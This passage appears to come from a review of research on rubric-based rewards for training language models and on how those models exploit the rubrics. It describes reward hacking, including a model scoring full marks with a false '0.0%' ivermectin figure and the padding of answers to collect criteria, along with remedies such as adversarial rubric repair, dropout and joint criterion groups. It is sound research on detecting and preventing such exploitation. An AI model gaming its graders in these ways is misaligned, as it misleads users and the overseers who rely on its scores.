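A rubric can also reward a false claim directly. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, asked language models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The evidence contained no prevention trials, so the honest answer was that no such figure could be derived. One model's rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials proved that the drug has no effect. A second model, which had seen the rubric and was trying to maximise its score, gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

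In this kind of gap, unlike the unchecked claim about calcium, the criterion itself pushes the model towards the error. Depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics, the attacking model found a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as the honest one in 8% to 26% of 150 such tasks. These rates depend heavily on how the answers are checked for dishonesty. On a harder set of 45 tasks, Qin and colleagues kept one model's rubrics, the attacking answers and their scores the same, and changed only the setup of the language model that checked the answers. The measured rates across three setups were 33.3%, 66.7% and 75.6%.

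## Which changes to a rubric reduce exploitation?

A model can exploit a rubric when no criterion covers a fault, when the grader gives credit too easily, or when many easy points outweigh one serious failure. Researchers have tried changing which criteria a rubric contains, how the criteria combine into a reward, and which criteria count at each step of training. Most of these changes raise scores, but a higher score from a stronger grader on the same criteria is little evidence about properties the criteria omit.

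### Diagnosing a faulty rubric

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi et al., 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can fail. Eight concern the criteria: subjective wording, claims the grader can't check, several requirements in one criterion, missing criteria, criteria that don't fit the task, overly rigid criteria, duplicates, and criteria that an answer can satisfy without being any better. The ninth is putting weight on the wrong criteria. A shorter list in *Are We Grading Properly?* also includes low signal, where answers of clearly different quality get almost the same score.

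Aich and colleagues introduced the eight criterion faults, one at a time, into 60 expert-written rubrics. They measured 17 properties of each rubric, such as how many of five simulated experts considered each criterion essential. A simple classifier identified the fault from these measurements in 75.0% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 56.7% of cases by reading the rubric directly. However, the classifier used the differences between each damaged rubric and its original, which a designer with a faulty rubric doesn't have.

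Average relevance, one of the measurements, can be exploited. Merging several criteria into one raises it, because each merged criterion relates to more of the task. A program that rewrote rubrics to raise average relevance would therefore produce compound criteria, which graders often credit when an answer meets only part of them.

Misplaced weights also occur in real rubrics. In 10 of the 48 expert rubrics where Aich and colleagues could make the comparison, the weights tended to favour criteria that the simulated experts thought less essential. Across all 60 rubrics, an answer that failed one essential criterion and met all the others could keep up to 95% of the marks on average. Aich and colleagues did not train a model on the damaged or repaired rubrics, so their work helps locate faults but does not show how much exploitation each causes.

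### Adding criteria during training

A designer can add criteria once training reveals what the rubric missed, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy replaces a proxy while the agent is working. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) automates this. At each training step, the current model and a comparison model each write eight answers to a prompt. The comparison model is either the original model or the version from the previous step. A language model examines the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric does not cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones, and the training algorithm uses the longer rubric for its update.

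The method has a simple justification if the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria. Let g\* be the average update that the true reward would produce and g the one that the rubric produces. Then

‖g\* − g‖ ≤ G · (total weight of the unlisted criteria)

where G depends on how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its parameters. If new criteria cover 40% of the unlisted weight, the bound falls by 40%. This assumes that the grader judges every listed criterion correctly and that the rubric gives each one its true weight.

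Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers against those of a reference model without using a rubric. The table also gives win rates corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training reward | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
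| Overall score from a language model | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Added criteria, compared with original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Added criteria, compared with previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

After the correction, fixed rubrics led to no improvement, while the added criteria improved results by two or three points. Some of these criteria, such as one against listing too many things, directly discouraged padding.

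The method cannot detect a fault that both answers in a pair share. Its instructions tell the language model to base every new criterion on one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge. If both answers recommend the same wrong dose, comparing them gives the language model no reason to add a criterion about the dose.

*DR Tulu* (2025) also uses rubrics that evolve during training, for a model that researches questions on the web. The model must link every non-trivial claim to a passage it retrieved, which makes it easier to check claims that nobody anticipated when writing the rubric.

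### Separating excellent answers from good ones

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that errors in a reward matter most among the answers it ranks highest. To see why, suppose 90% of a model's answers are poor, 9% are good and 1% are excellent. A common training objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. Maximizing it multiplies each answer's original probability by a number proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward.

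If the rubric gives good and excellent answers the same reward, good answers remain nine times as common as excellent ones, however small β is. If excellent answers earn 0.1 more and β is 0.02, they rise from 10% to 94% of the two groups combined. Mistakes in ranking poor answers matter much less, because training makes all poor answers rare.

The proposed remedy is to collect strong answers from sources other than the model in training and have another language model write criteria that distinguish between them. But these answers may not contain the faults that training will later produce. If none of them is padded, for example, comparing them gives little reason to write a criterion against padding.

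### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for such faults deliberately. A language model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and describes the failure. If the answer gets full marks, a separate judge without access to the rubric checks that the failure is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer agrees that it preserves the other valid criteria. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

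In one example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. Adding a check on the location prevents this.

They tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a language model ranked the better answer higher in 70.1% of cases, with ties counted as half. *Chasing the Tail* reached 74.0% and the repaired rubrics 77.1%. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing bad answers. Longer rubrics do not explain the improvement, since the average number of criteria on one group of tests rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

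The repaired rubrics also led to better models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 ordinary user requests, and these rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, the repaired rubrics beat directly written ones by 6.2 points for the weakest model but only 0.7 for the strongest. On HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training, the advantage was between 1.8 and 2.6 points.

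Repairs can address only faults that the attacker produces and the judge detects. The same language model does both jobs, so a false claim that it judges to be true will pass. A specific repair may also miss similar faults. For example, a criterion about the location of Paris does not catch a false claim about its population. A broader criterion against any false statement would catch it, but only if the grader can tell that the claim is false.

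### Requiring criteria to hold together

Even with better criteria, an answer scored by a weighted sum can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. Suppose someone with chest pain asks for advice, and the rubric has seven criteria of equal weight. A long answer that meets six of them but doesn't say to call an ambulance can score higher than a focused answer that does.

| Group | Criterion | Focused answer | Long answer |
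|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care | Call an ambulance now | Yes | No |
| Urgent care | Do not drive yourself | Yes | Yes |
| Urgent care | Sit down and rest | Yes | Yes |
| Urgent care | Watch for these signs of worsening | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | It may be a heart attack | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | Two other possible causes | No | Yes |
| Explanation | Tests the hospital will do | No | Yes |
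| | Weighted sum | 5/7 = 0.71 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| | Credit only for complete groups | 4/7 = 0.57 | 3/7 = 0.43 |

The long answer wins under the weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes awarding a group's weight only if an answer meets every criterion in that group. This reverses the ranking here.

Joint groups also change how much reward a model gains by improving on each criterion. Suppose it recommends an ambulance in 20% of its answers and meets each of the other urgent-care criteria in 90%, independently. Under a weighted sum, going from never to always meeting any one criterion adds 1/7, or 0.14, to the average reward. With joint groups, the gain for "sit down and rest" is 4/7 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.09, because most answers still fail the group by not recommending an ambulance. The gain for recommending an ambulance is 4/7 × 0.9³, or 0.42.

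In the full method, ProRubric, a language model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. For example, a clause might withhold the group's credit if the answer delays urgent care. The researchers repeated the previous section's medical experiment with several other rewards and scored the models on the same two sets of HealthBench criteria.

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Ordinary criteria |
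|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in joint groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights barely reduced exploitation. Scoring criteria in joint groups did reduce it, as did having the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall score. Partial credit within the joint groups worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. The benefit therefore seems to come from no longer scoring each criterion in isolation, and all-or-nothing groups are only one way to do this.

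Grouping criteria only partly solves the problem. The reward still adds up the groups, so a model can gain by covering more of them, and the model trained with ProRubric wrote answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Putting all criteria into one group would remove this incentive. When this was tried, however, every answer got the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets sampled for a prompt, which left the model nothing to learn from in those sets. Joint groups built from the original criteria also miss any property that those criteria don't mention. Failure clauses can cover such a property, but only if someone thinks of the failure.

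### Adding an overall judgement

A designer can instead add one criterion that scores the answer as a whole. That score can reflect any fault the grader notices, even one the rubric doesn't mention.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a fixed criterion for whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Adding it to the weighted sum raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as regrouping did. It also raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1 when added to ProRubric, and from 36.7 to 44.1 when the grader gave one overall score for the whole rubric. Scores on the ordinary criteria did not fall. The researchers do not count this as part of their method, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria.

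However, this criterion makes the signal less reliable. The grader rejected 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on it, and when a stronger model reviewed a sample of these rejections, it found 52.0% of the sample unwarranted. The criterion also discourages padding far more than it protects essential advice. Adding terms from the rubric to the answers raised the rejection rate to 81.7%, but deleting the most important sentence raised it only to 57.1%.

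An overall judgement also works poorly as the only reward. Rezaei and colleagues found that a model trained on an overall score did worse than the original model on AlpacaEval after the length correction. Their model trained on expert prompts answered 34.5% of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 34.7% for the original and 36.2% for a model trained with fixed human-written rubrics.

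### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but scores answers on a random part of it. At each training step, the method drops between 20% and 60% of the criteria, keeping at least three. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only on some steps.

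Every 20 steps, they score the model's answers on a separate benchmark using both the training grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. As in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, they take it as a sign of exploitation when the training grader's score keeps rising while the stronger grader's falls. A constant bias in either grader could not produce this pattern, though a bias that changes with the model's style could.

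The table gives the stronger grader's scores for Qwen3-8B. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In each subject, the model trained on the full rubric scored higher at its peak than either dropout model did later, so stopping training at the peak would have helped more than dropout. Stopping there requires occasional checks with a better grader. Yang, Guo and colleagues could afford these checks even though their better grader cost 20 times as much per token.

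Nearly all their results come from single training runs. The exception is a smaller model trained on medical prompts with half the criteria dropped. Its late score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 with the full rubric, so the first run's 3.0-point gain disappeared in the second.

Dropout cannot directly help with a property that no criterion mentions. Two answers that differ only in that property get the same score on the full rubric and on any subset of its criteria. In the sodium bicarbonate example, the false claim about calcium would not lower the score, whichever criteria remained.

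On average, randomly dropping a fraction f of a rubric's criteria multiplies an answer's lead over the others by 1 − f, which has no effect once the algorithm rescales the scores. But dropout also adds noise, and adds more of it to a lead that depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on one criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but their standard deviations are 2 and 1. The extra noise may slow the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion. If those tricks also cause padding or false claims, dropout could indirectly reduce these faults too. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this explanation as an intuition and have not established it.

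Duplicate criteria make random dropping less effective. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes them 50% of the time. In the runs Yang, Guo and colleagues compared, dropping criteria in blocks raised late scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

### Demanding evidence and revising the wording

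*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) addresses cases where a grader credits an answer for content it does not contain. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer mentions only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader still marks the criterion as met.

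Researchers took 1,000 answers that had each earned credit for a rubric criterion and deleted the content that criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

Their method has the grader give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content. The lowest of the three counts. Two further scores apply to the whole answer:

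reward = min(rubric score, support for all claims) × (1 + quality)/2

Quality is the lowest of the scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer with a perfect rubric score, a support score of 0.6 and a quality of 0.5 gets 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. Unlike dropout, this reward could penalise the false claim about calcium if the grader recognised it as unsupported. A smaller part of the training reward depends on whether a second model can answer factual questions using only the response.

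After each stage of training, the method also raises the weights of the kinds of criteria that the model fails more often than average. Limits on the weights prevent an optional item from outweighing an essential one. A language model then proposes clearer wording based on the model's recent answers. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A revision must make the grader agree more closely with a reference panel without changing the original requirement. This rule prevents the rubric from drifting towards what the model already does, but it also prevents revisions from adding a missing criterion.

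On PubMedQA, a test with known answers, Qwen3-4B scored 72.4% after ordinary rubric training and 78.4% with MetaRubric. Its accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 10.6 to 13.0, but Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, reached 13.3 without MetaRubric's changes to the rubric. Each setting was run only once, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from reduced exploitation and how much from generally better training. When Fan and Yoon removed the evidence checks, the HealthBench-Hard score fell by 1.2 points. Keeping both the rubric's wording and its weights fixed lowered it by 3.2 points.

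### Did the tests measure anything outside the rubric?

To evaluate a remedy for missing criteria, a study needs a test that can detect what the training rubric missed. The studies differ in how well their tests could do this.

| Remedy | Can it register a property that the original rubric omits? | Broadest test of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria added during training | Yes, if the compared answers differ in it | Preferences without a rubric |
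| Rubrics repaired by attack | Yes, if the attacker finds the fault | Preferences without a rubric, and physicians' criteria |
| Joint groups of original criteria | No | Physicians' criteria |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | Only if a failure clause names it | Physicians' criteria, and preferences without a rubric |
| Dropout | No | New criteria under a stronger grader |
| MetaRubric | Partly, through scores for support and quality | Questions with known answers |

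The dropout test is broader than grading again with the training rubric, because its benchmarks use different criteria. It still measures only what those criteria list. Preferences given without a rubric can reflect any fault the judge notices, but they also reflect the judge's own tastes, such as a preference for long answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison that had revealed the original problem, in which judges choose between the trained and untrained models without a rubric. After weighted-sum training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 65.7% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. After training with ProRubric, these figures fell to 33.1% and 80.2%, so GPT-5.6-luna still preferred the untrained model in most such pairs.
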